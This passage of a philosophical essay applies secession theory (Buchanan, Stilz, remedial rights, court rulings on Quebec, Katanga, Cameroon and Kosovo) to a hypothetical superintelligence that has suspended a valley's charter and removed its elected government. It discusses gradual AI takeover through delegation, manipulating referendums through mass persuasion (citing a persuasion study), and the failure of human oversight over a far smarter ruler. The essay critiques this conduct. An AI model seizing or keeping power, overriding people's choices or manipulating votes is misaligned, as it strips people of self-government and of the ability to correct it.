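Buchanan's third condition for legitimacy, non-usurpation, concerns how a ruler came to power. A ruler fails it only if displacing the earlier legitimate state involved "a serious act of injustice", as Stilz quotes it. Because the condition is about the takeover, the ruler cannot repair this failure just by governing well. The same idea underlies unjust annexation, one of Buchanan's grounds for secession, which allows people whose state was absorbed to take their territory back.

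Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are his main example. They became independent after the First World War. In 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to divide Eastern Europe between them. Soviet troops occupied the three countries in June 1940. Each held an election in which voters could choose only approved candidates, and the new parliaments asked to join the Soviet Union, which annexed all three that August. The United States and many other countries never accepted the annexation as lawful.

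Lithuania declared its independence restored in March 1990. The following January, Soviet troops killed 14 people in Vilnius, and in February about 93% of voters in a Lithuanian referendum supported independence. Estonia and Latvia declared full independence during the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, and the Soviet Union recognized all three in September.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Baltic peoples' secession from the Soviet Union simply as taking back territory that international law had recognized as theirs. On this ground, they did not have to prove that they were badly governed in 1991, although Soviet rule had been brutal, especially under Stalin, who deported tens of thousands of Baltic families. They could have asked for their countries back even if Moscow had run excellent schools and hospitals since 1940.

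Stilz thinks it is unclear what value justifies the non-usurpation condition. Buchanan's human-rights account gives no obvious reason to care who governed first, especially if a superintelligence would protect people's basic rights better than the government it replaced.

The Baltic case makes her complaint more pressing. Lithuania had been under authoritarian rule since a coup in 1926, and Estonia and Latvia since 1934. All three had held free elections before that, so democracy was presumably feasible. By the standard of Buchanan's 2002 article, their governments in 1940 were therefore not fully legitimate. Hardly anyone thinks this made the annexation less wrong. Either a state needs only modest legitimacy to be protected from annexation, or the wrong did not depend on the quality of the displaced governments.

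Buchanan could defend the condition on practical grounds, since a rule against conquest discourages wars between states. That reason is weak if a superintelligence takes power bloodlessly and no rival is left to discourage. He could appeal to democracy instead, but a conqueror can give everyone a vote, as the imagined French annexation of Libya showed. The most natural defense is that people have a claim to keep institutions they have made together, which is close to Stilz's own view. If Buchanan adopted it, he would find it harder to deny that ruling people who reject the ruler also wrongs them.

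The condition does not protect every government. If the valley's rulers had been massacring people, the superintelligence would not have displaced a legitimate state by removing them. In his 2002 article, Buchanan leaves open whether a government of military occupation could be legitimate. A superintelligence that stepped in after a collapse, kept order and prepared for elections might be legitimate too. But the valley had a working elected government, and nobody has accused it of violating basic rights.

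The valley's claim depends on its earlier status. If it was an independent state, its case resembles Lithuania's, and it can ask for its territory back. If it was already a self-governing region, the superintelligence removed its government without annexing it, and the removal is better understood as part of the broken charter, as in Kosovo. If the superintelligence instead overthrew the human government of the whole order, every region would have the same complaint, and the obvious remedy would be to restore that government. The valley would have a stronger case for leaving if the other regions were happy with their new ruler and did not want the old government back.

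### Force, delegation and a vote

A superintelligence could take power by force without hurting anyone, for example by locking ministers out of their offices and stopping their orders from reaching officials. This would be a much smaller crime than an invasion that killed thousands, but it would still deprive people of their government. On the annexation ground, that loss is the relevant injustice, and any deaths are a separate one.

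Power might also pass to the superintelligence gradually. Suppose the valley's government has 20 departments and asks the superintelligence to take over one each year. Every transfer is lawful, and most are popular because the services improve. After 20 years the ministers have little to do, and the superintelligence dissolves the government. It could argue that this last step took almost no power from the valley, which had already handed over the rest.

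The strength of this defense depends on whether the valley could have taken the departments back. If ministers could have reclaimed the hospitals at any time, they had delegated the work but kept the authority, which dissolving the government took away. If nobody in the valley still knew how to run hospitals, the power to reclaim them had become mostly theoretical. The loss would then have happened gradually, with no clear moment for the valley to object. The valley's government would share the blame, but so would the superintelligence if it saw the dependence growing and said nothing.

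John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) offers a reason to doubt that the ministers could give away their authority at all. Locke argued that a legislature cannot transfer its power to make laws because it holds that power on behalf of the people, who chose their representatives to make laws, not to choose other lawmakers. On this view, the valley's government could hire the superintelligence but could not install it as a permanent ruler without asking the voters.

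A valid vote would be the best defense against a charge of usurpation. The valley would have to vote separately, with a real alternative on offer, before the superintelligence had taken control. Crimea's referendum in March 2014 did not meet the last condition. Officially, 96.77% of voters chose to join Russia, but Renzo notes that Russian troops had already secured the peninsula and that most observers consider the result unreliable. A superintelligence could raise the same doubt without soldiers if it already controlled people's incomes and news, because voters might reasonably wonder what would happen if they said no.

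It is less clear how large the majority should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why a simple majority should be enough for secession when the United States requires supermajorities for constitutional amendments. Handing a whole government to a superintelligence seems at least as consequential as an amendment and may be much harder to reverse, so a 51% vote would be a poor basis for permanent rule.

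Even a unanimous vote might not justify permanent rule. Mill thought that a person cannot validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. A population that votes itself an irremovable ruler does something similar, and it also decides for people not yet born. A valid vote could give the superintelligence a term of office, after which it would need a new vote to continue.

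The superintelligence asked nobody in the valley for consent. It cannot rely on how people would have voted under ideal conditions, for the same reason it cannot rely on an idealized release from the charter. The fourth act could be less serious, but only if the valley's government had already handed over most of its work, gradually and freely. Otherwise, if the valley was an independent state, taking it over was an unjust annexation, and if it was a region, the removal makes the breach of its charter much worse.

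### Whether later acceptance cures a wrongful start

In 1893 a group of American planters and businessmen overthrew Hawaii's queen, with American marines in the streets of Honolulu. The United States annexed the islands in 1898. Stilz thinks there was a case for restoring the monarchy at first, but that it weakened as the planters lost their political power and discrimination against Hawaiians gradually declined. She cites a referendum in which 93% voted for statehood, which she dates to 1954 but which took place in June 1959. In her view, Hawaii by then had a reasonably just government that was widely accepted, so there was no longer any reason to restore independence.

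The 1959 statehood vote could not show that Native Hawaiians had accepted the loss of their country. The ballot did not offer independence. It asked whether Hawaii should immediately become a state, and a no vote would have left it an American territory. The vote was also open to people from all over the islands, and only about a sixth of the population was Native Hawaiian by then. In 1897, more than half of Native Hawaiians had signed petitions against annexation. In 1993 the United States Congress apologized for the overthrow and acknowledged that Native Hawaiians had never directly given up their claims to sovereignty.

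| Place | Annexed | Vote | Choice on the ballot | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 1898 | 1959 | Immediate statehood, yes or no | 93% yes |
| Lithuania | 1940 | 1991 | Independence, yes or no | 93% yes |
| Eritrea | 1962 | 1993 | Independence, yes or no | 99.8% yes |
| Crimea | 2014 | 2014 | Join Russia, or more autonomy within Ukraine | 97% for Russia |

A state that took power wrongfully can still sometimes become legitimate if its people later accept it. Otherwise hardly any state would be legitimate, since most began with some conquest. But Stilz requires that people's affirmation be free of coercion and indoctrination, and a fair test should also let them choose independence. By those standards, Hawaii is a plausible but unproven example of acceptance.

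A different approach is to limit how far back a group may go to claim a state it once had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls setting this limit the moral statute of limitations problem. According to Stilz, Buchanan suggests 1945 as the cut-off. Read strictly, this would exclude the Baltic states, which the Soviet Union annexed in 1940. Buchanan could perhaps answer that the Soviet Union retook them from Germany in 1944 and was still consolidating its control after 1945, but the need for such an answer shows how arbitrary a fixed date can be.

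Time limits have some justification, because people build homes and families around existing borders and those who did the wrong eventually die. Jeremy Waldron argued in 1992 that changed circumstances can also make an unjust situation just. In his example, one group wrongly starts drinking from another's waterhole. A drought then dries up every other waterhole, so the owners would have to share theirs anyway, and the newcomers are no longer doing wrong by drinking there.

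None of this transfers easily to a superintelligence. It might govern for 500 years, so the original wrongdoer would still be in power, and any fixed time limit would reward it for waiting. It could also bring about the changes that made its rule seem necessary. If the valley's people no longer knew how to run their own hospitals after a century of excellent service, independence might be dangerous, but the superintelligence would have caused that danger.

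A superintelligence could also change the population. Ethnic Latvians fell from about three quarters of Latvia's population before the war to 52% in 1989, partly because the Soviet Union deported Latvians and moved in workers from elsewhere. If this had continued for another generation, a referendum on independence might have failed. A superintelligence could get a similar result kindly, by offering people beautiful houses in the valley.

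It therefore seems better to judge the claim by what people do than by how much time has passed. The claim should not weaken as long as the valley's people keep asking for their government back and the superintelligence keeps refusing. Three votes in ten years are clearly enough to sustain it. The superintelligence could end the claim by restoring the elected government, letting it work for some years and then holding a vote with independence as an option. If the valley's people then chose the superintelligence, they would have little left to complain about.

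## Who may judge the grievance, and what must be tried first

The broken charter and the displaced government are the valley's strongest complaints, but under a remedial theory secession is a last resort, and a complaint alone does not entitle anyone to it. The valley's people must be able to show that the injustice happened and that nothing milder would correct it. They also need someone to judge their case, and the obvious authority in the larger order is the superintelligence they are complaining about.

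### Remedies short of independence

The League of Nations applied the last-resort condition in one of its first disputes. The Åland Islands belonged to Finland, but nearly all the islanders spoke Swedish and most wanted to join Sweden. In 1921 the League's rapporteurs advised against separation. They thought a minority should separate only if its state lacked the will or the power to give it just and effective guarantees. Finland kept the islands and promised to protect Swedish-language schooling and local land ownership, under the supervision of the League's Council. Åland is still a self-governing part of Finland.

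In the valley, the lesser remedies would run roughly from the smallest change to the largest:

1. **Reversing the act.** The superintelligence reopens the pilgrimage route or stops closing the schools.
2. **Compensation.** Some losses outlast a reversal. If nobody has trained teachers in the valley's language for ten years, the superintelligence could pay for new textbooks and a new generation of teachers.
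3. **A veto over defined matters.** Laws on schools, language and religion take effect in the valley only if its elected representatives agree.
4. **A restored or wider autonomy agreement.** The charter returns, perhaps with added powers over courts or policing, along with an elected government to use them.

Reversal and compensation address what the ruler has already done, while a veto or a charter also protects against what the ruler may do next. The pilgrims might need only an open road. People who have lost a charter and a government need more, because a ruler who reversed both acts could later repeat them.

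The valley does not have to spend years on each remedy in turn. It can skip those with no real chance of working, just as surgery can be a last resort for a patient who has not tried every drug. But it does have to ask for the charter back, and its three votes were about independence. If its people have never asked, a remedial theorist could fairly tell them to do that first.

If the valley's people have suffered an injustice, a benevolent ruler might seem bound to correct it, because it cares about them and a superintelligence could restore a charter with very little effort. Secession would then never be necessary, and the people would have a remedial right to secede that they could never use.

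This argument assumes that the superintelligence agrees it has done something wrong. If it believes that people's idealized selves approve of its acts, it will see nothing to correct. It would also have the same reason to refuse every remedy on the list. If the valley's idealized selves do not want self-government, they presumably do not want a veto or a charter either. Once the superintelligence has refused one request on these grounds, the valley has little reason to make the other three.

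The superintelligence might have a better reason for refusing, such as the danger of an epidemic, but if it were acting in good faith, it would still offer every part of the charter except control of health. A human government can also refuse because it lacks the money or because its coalition would collapse. A superintelligence has few such excuses. In the terms of the League's rapporteurs, it has the power to give guarantees, so if it gives none, it lacks the will.

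The ruler could also keep the last-resort condition from ever being met by restoring the charter whenever the valley was about to leave and suspending it again afterwards. Outside pressure helped to prevent this in South Tyrol, a mostly German-speaking province of Italy. Italy promised the province autonomy in 1946, but then placed it in a larger region with an Italian-speaking majority. Austria took the dispute to the United Nations in 1960, Italy granted a much stronger autonomy statute in 1972, and Austria declared the matter settled in 1992. The remedy worked without secession, but it took 46 years and required a neighboring state that could keep complaining.

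### When leaving is dangerous

How grave an injustice the valley must show may depend on what would happen if it left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that all existing theories of secession neglect these consequences, and compares two cases.

In June 1905 Norway's parliament declared the union with Sweden dissolved. In a referendum that August, 368,208 people voted for the dissolution and 184 voted against it. The two countries then negotiated terms and separated peacefully. The Encyclopedia argues that it would have been unreasonable for Sweden to insist that Norwegians first prove they had suffered a serious injustice, because their leaving threatened nobody and did Sweden relatively little harm.

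Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in 1991. About one in eight of its inhabitants was a Serb, and many Serbs remembered Croatian massacres in the Second World War. The new state made no commitment to minority rights, and Serbian leaders who wanted a Greater Serbia easily mobilized Croatia's Serbs for war. The fighting there killed about 20,000 people, and the war that followed in Bosnia killed about 100,000. The Encyclopedia holds that where the danger is this great, a group may secede only as a last resort against extreme violence or other gross violations of basic rights. Even those might not justify a secession that was likely to set off a nuclear war.

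A claim-right to secede puts other people under a duty not to interfere. If a secession will probably start a massacre, the neighbors have no such duty, and may even have a duty to stop it. On this view, the danger prevents the group from having a right to secede, rather than outweighing a right it already has. Where the danger is slight, according to the Encyclopedia, a group may have a right to leave even if it has suffered no injustice, which no purely remedial theory accepts.

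That conclusion could help the valley a great deal. A superintelligence could probably make the separation as safe as Norway's by supervising the new border, protecting the 29% who did not vote to leave, and continuing to supply medicines. The more capable and benevolent it is, the less dangerous the separation is, and the less injustice the valley has to prove.

Only dangers that would remain if the superintelligence behaved well should raise the threshold for secession again, not violence it chose itself. An independent valley might build an unsafe superintelligence of its own, or a laboratory there might release a pathogen that the present ruler would have contained. Dangers of that size could justify a very high threshold, or independence with permanent inspection of laboratories and computers. But the valley would have to rely on somebody's estimate of these dangers, and the best forecaster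 is the ruler, which wants the valley to stay.

### What courts have decided

Judges have considered claims like the valley's several times, though never against a benevolent ruler.

In 1995, Quebec voters rejected sovereignty by about one percentage point. Three years later, the Supreme Court of Canada advised in *Reference re Secession of Quebec* that the province had no right to secede unilaterally under Canadian or international law. International law gives such a right to colonized peoples and to peoples under foreign domination. Some commentators extend it, "as a last resort", to a people that cannot meaningfully exercise self-determination inside its state. The Court left open whether international law recognizes this third case, because Quebec fell far short of it. Quebecers, for example, had held the office of prime minister for almost 40 of the previous 50 years.

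The Supreme Court of Canada also held that if a clear majority of Quebecers voted to leave on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have to negotiate. The vote would have no legal effect by itself, and the talks would have no predetermined outcome. The judges left it to politicians to decide what counted as clear. In 2000 Canada's Parliament passed a law letting the House of Commons decide, so one party to any future dispute gave itself a large role in judging it. Quebec's legislature responded with a law stating that 50% plus one vote was enough.

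In *Katangese Peoples' Congress v. Zaire* (1995), the president of a Katangan movement asked the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which hears complaints under Africa's human rights charter, to recognize Katanga's independence. The president alleged no human rights violation except the denial of self-determination. The Commission replied that a people can also exercise self-determination through local government, federalism or any other arrangement that the people want and that respects the state's territorial integrity. It saw no evidence that Katangans were shut out of government or suffered abuses serious enough to call Zaire's territorial integrity into question. The Commission therefore concluded that Katanga had to choose a form of self-determination that kept it within Zaire.

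This left open what would happen if a people did have such evidence, and whether it would need evidence of both wrongs or only one. The question came back in *Kevin Mgwanga Gunme et al / Cameroon*, which 14 people brought on behalf of Southern Cameroon, a territory that Britain had once administered for the United Nations. A 1961 plebiscite had let its people choose to join Nigeria or Cameroon, but not to become independent. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (2009) found that Cameroon had violated many of the complainants' rights, but it still rejected secession, treating the Katanga test as requiring both grave abuses and exclusion from government. It recommended that the two main separatist organizations become political parties, "abandon secessionism" and enter into constructive dialogue with the government. It offered to mediate and asked for a report within 180 days.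 It did not say what the complainants could do if the dialogue failed, and a separatist war began in the region in 2017.

A year after the Cameroon decision, the International Court of Justice issued its advisory opinion on Kosovo, *Accordance with International Law of the Unilateral Declaration of Independence* (2010). The General Assembly had asked only whether the declaration was in accordance with international law, and the judges found that it broke no rule. *An Analysis of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion* (2010) explains that the Court read the question narrowly and put remedial secession outside it, so the opinion did not find that Kosovo had a right to secede. Muharremi, in *Note on the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Kosovo*, describes a significant public reaction across the world that nonetheless treated the opinion as support for Kosovo's independence and a precedent for other secessionists.

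None of these rulings granted anyone a right to secede, but the Canadian court and the African Commission left room for one. Their tests concern what a state does to people and whether it lets them take part in government, so even a well-meaning ruler could fail these tests. The valley's case is much stronger than Quebec's, since its people have no share in governing the larger order and have also lost their own government. The superintelligence might answer that it has not singled out the valley, because no other region has a share either. That would be a good answer to a charge of discrimination, but people in every region would still be excluded from government.

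Under the African test, the valley would have a strong case if it only had to prove exclusion from government. If it also had to prove grave abuses, its case would be weak unless the judges counted slow cultural suppression as a grave abuse.

The rulings also show why outside judges find lesser remedies hard to enforce. The African Commission said it was obliged to uphold Zaire's territorial integrity, and it could only recommend dialogue to Cameroon. Buchanan, quoted by the human rights scholar Weldehaimanot, complained in 2003 that international law offers no coherent support for forms of self-determination short of independence, and no principled way of telling when they are appropriate. A group that courts keep sending back to negotiate therefore has little help in winning concessions.

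### A judge in its own cause

In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke ruled for Thomas Bonham, a doctor whom London's College of Physicians had fined and jailed for practicing without its license. Coke objected in part that the College kept half of such fines and so acted as judge in its own cause. Its members surely knew more about medicine than he did, but he didn't think that made them fit to decide the case.

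A superintelligence that wanted nothing for itself would lack the College's motive, but it would still be reviewing its own decisions. A benevolent ruler can do that badly for reasons other than greed.

Suppose the superintelligence overrides the valley's wishes 200 times a year and is right about people's idealized values 95% of the time, which is far better than any human government could achieve. On average, ten overrides a year will be wrong even by its own standard. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 28,000, and the chance that it is right about all four of the disputed acts is about 81%.

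The valley's people cannot tell which ten overrides are wrong, because being overruled feels much the same either way. The superintelligence cannot tell either, since it would not have made an override it knew was mistaken. The best-informed judge available is therefore mistaken on exactly the decisions where the valley most needs a good judge, and an appeal to it will usually produce the same answer. The ten mistakes may also have a common cause. If the superintelligence slightly undervalues people's attachment to their language, most of its errors could affect the schools, year after year. Even the 95% figure would have to come from the superintelligence, since nobody else could calculate it.

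These are reasons for an outside judge, but a human judge would have trouble telling mistaken overrides from correct ones. A panel might, for example, recognize 80% of the mistaken overrides but also object to 20% of the correct ones.

| | Overrides a year | Panel objects to |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken by the ruler's own standard | 10 | 8 |
| Correct by that standard | 190 | 38 |
| Total | 200 | 46 |

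The panel would be right in only 8 of its 46 objections, or about 17%. If it could cancel overrides, it would stop 8 that did not serve people's idealized values, but also 38 that did. A defender of the superintelligence could fairly say that such a panel would do more harm than good.

It could still be useful without the power to cancel anything. If it sent the 46 back with its reasons, the superintelligence would have a short list containing most of its mistakes, along with arguments it might not have considered. The superintelligence would also have to explain itself to someone.

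A second superintelligence might be a better judge. But if the same people built both in the same way, the second could share the first one's mistakes and so confirm them. If rivals built it, it might have its own reasons for wanting the valley to leave. The valley's people would also be no better able to check its judgment than that of the superintelligence governing them.

Rost thinks the difficulty is general, because a superintelligence would understand its overseers far better than they understood it. Rost also argues that checks which work independently in human government would fail together, because they all depend on people being able to oversee the ruler. Adding an ombudsman and an appeals board would not help much if neither could follow the evidence.

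On a theory like Buchanan's, a court has to decide whether the superintelligence suspended the charter, whether anyone voted on replacing the government, and whether the valley asked for a remedy and did not get one. Ordinary judges can settle these questions from public records, without deciding whether the superintelligence is right about idealized values. They would still need judgment to decide whether a breach was serious, as they do in every important case, but they would not need to be as intelligent as the superintelligence.

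The superintelligence could give evidence, for instance on how dangerous independence would be, much as a surgeon sued by a patient may explain the operation in court. Even if the surgeon is the best in the country, someone else decides the case.

If the superintelligence would not obey the court, the judgment would only be advice. It could still matter, because a ruler who ignored a fair ruling would have shown that milder remedies had failed. If the superintelligence refused to let any outside body hear the case, the valley would have to judge for itself. John Locke accepted that subjects may do this when their ruler recognizes no judge on earth between them.

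But the valley is also a party to the dispute and may exaggerate its complaints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that without impartial institutions, a permissive rule could encourage secessions that don't meet the rule's own conditions. The warning is about theories that require only a majority vote for secession, but groups can also misjudge their own grievances. It seems reasonable to trust whichever side will accept a fair outside judge. If the superintelligence accepted one and the valley refused, the valley's claim would look much weaker.

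### When a vote speaks for the voters

Even if the grievance is established, the valley's people may not want to leave because of it. They have to choose secession, and every theory needs an account of what makes that choice genuinely theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of authentic voice.

Suppose the superintelligence talks to everyone in the valley before a fourth vote, and a majority then chooses to stay. To get that majority, it would need to change the minds of only about 30% of those who had voted to leave. AI systems much weaker than a superintelligence can already change many people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British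 policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus, and the AI raised them by 21.3%.

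The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and people's sense that the persuader had made things up was only 0.05.

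When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

The participants were paid volunteers discussing policies with strangers, and people may hold much more firmly to a view about their homeland that they have voted for three times. But a superintelligence might be far more persuasive than the systems in the experiments, and it could talk to people every day. The researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

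A vote can still have value after the superintelligence has persuaded voters. If it truthfully told people that independence would close their hospitals, and they decided to stay, their choice would be better informed. But the vote is suspect if they chose to stay because of thousands of claims they had no chance to check. It would then also fail Stilz's requirement that people's acceptance of a ruler be free of manipulation. Voters also could not rely on the superintelligence's developers to vouch for its intentions because, as Rost reports, current methods for examining the inside of an AI model can identify individual features but do not explain the model's decisions.

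The experiments suggest some safeguards. The valley could vote several months after campaigning ended, when much of a brief campaign's effect would have worn off. The superintelligence could campaign only at human length and speed. Both sides could also have equally able AI advocates, supplied by someone other than the superintelligence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever controls persuasive AI can influence a contest by deciding which positions it will argue for, even when everyone has equal access. A vote to stay should count if it were held under these conditions and independence were a real option.

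A vote to leave can also rest on mistakes. Half of those who choose independence might wrongly believe that the superintelligence will go on running their hospitals for free. Voters in ordinary referendums make similar mistakes, and the results still stand. On a remedial theory, this mistake matters less than it may seem, because the vote does not create the grievance. If the superintelligence broke the charter, it did so regardless of what voters believe about hospitals. A mistaken belief that it had broken the charter would be more serious.

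The superintelligence could publish what it would and would not provide after independence and ask for another vote, but it would have to accept the result. If it kept announcing new facts and calling new votes until the valley chose to stay, it would be treating only one answer as informed.

A mistaken vote is less dangerous if people can correct it. The superintelligence could promise to readmit the valley if its people changed their minds within ten years, and if they voted to stay, they could be guaranteed another vote later. Neither promise would fully protect the 29% who did not vote to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that opponents of a secession may sometimes deserve dual citizenship, or compensation for what they lose under the new state. In the valley, that might mean letting them keep seeing the superintelligence's doctors, and paying for their move if they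 would rather live under its rule.
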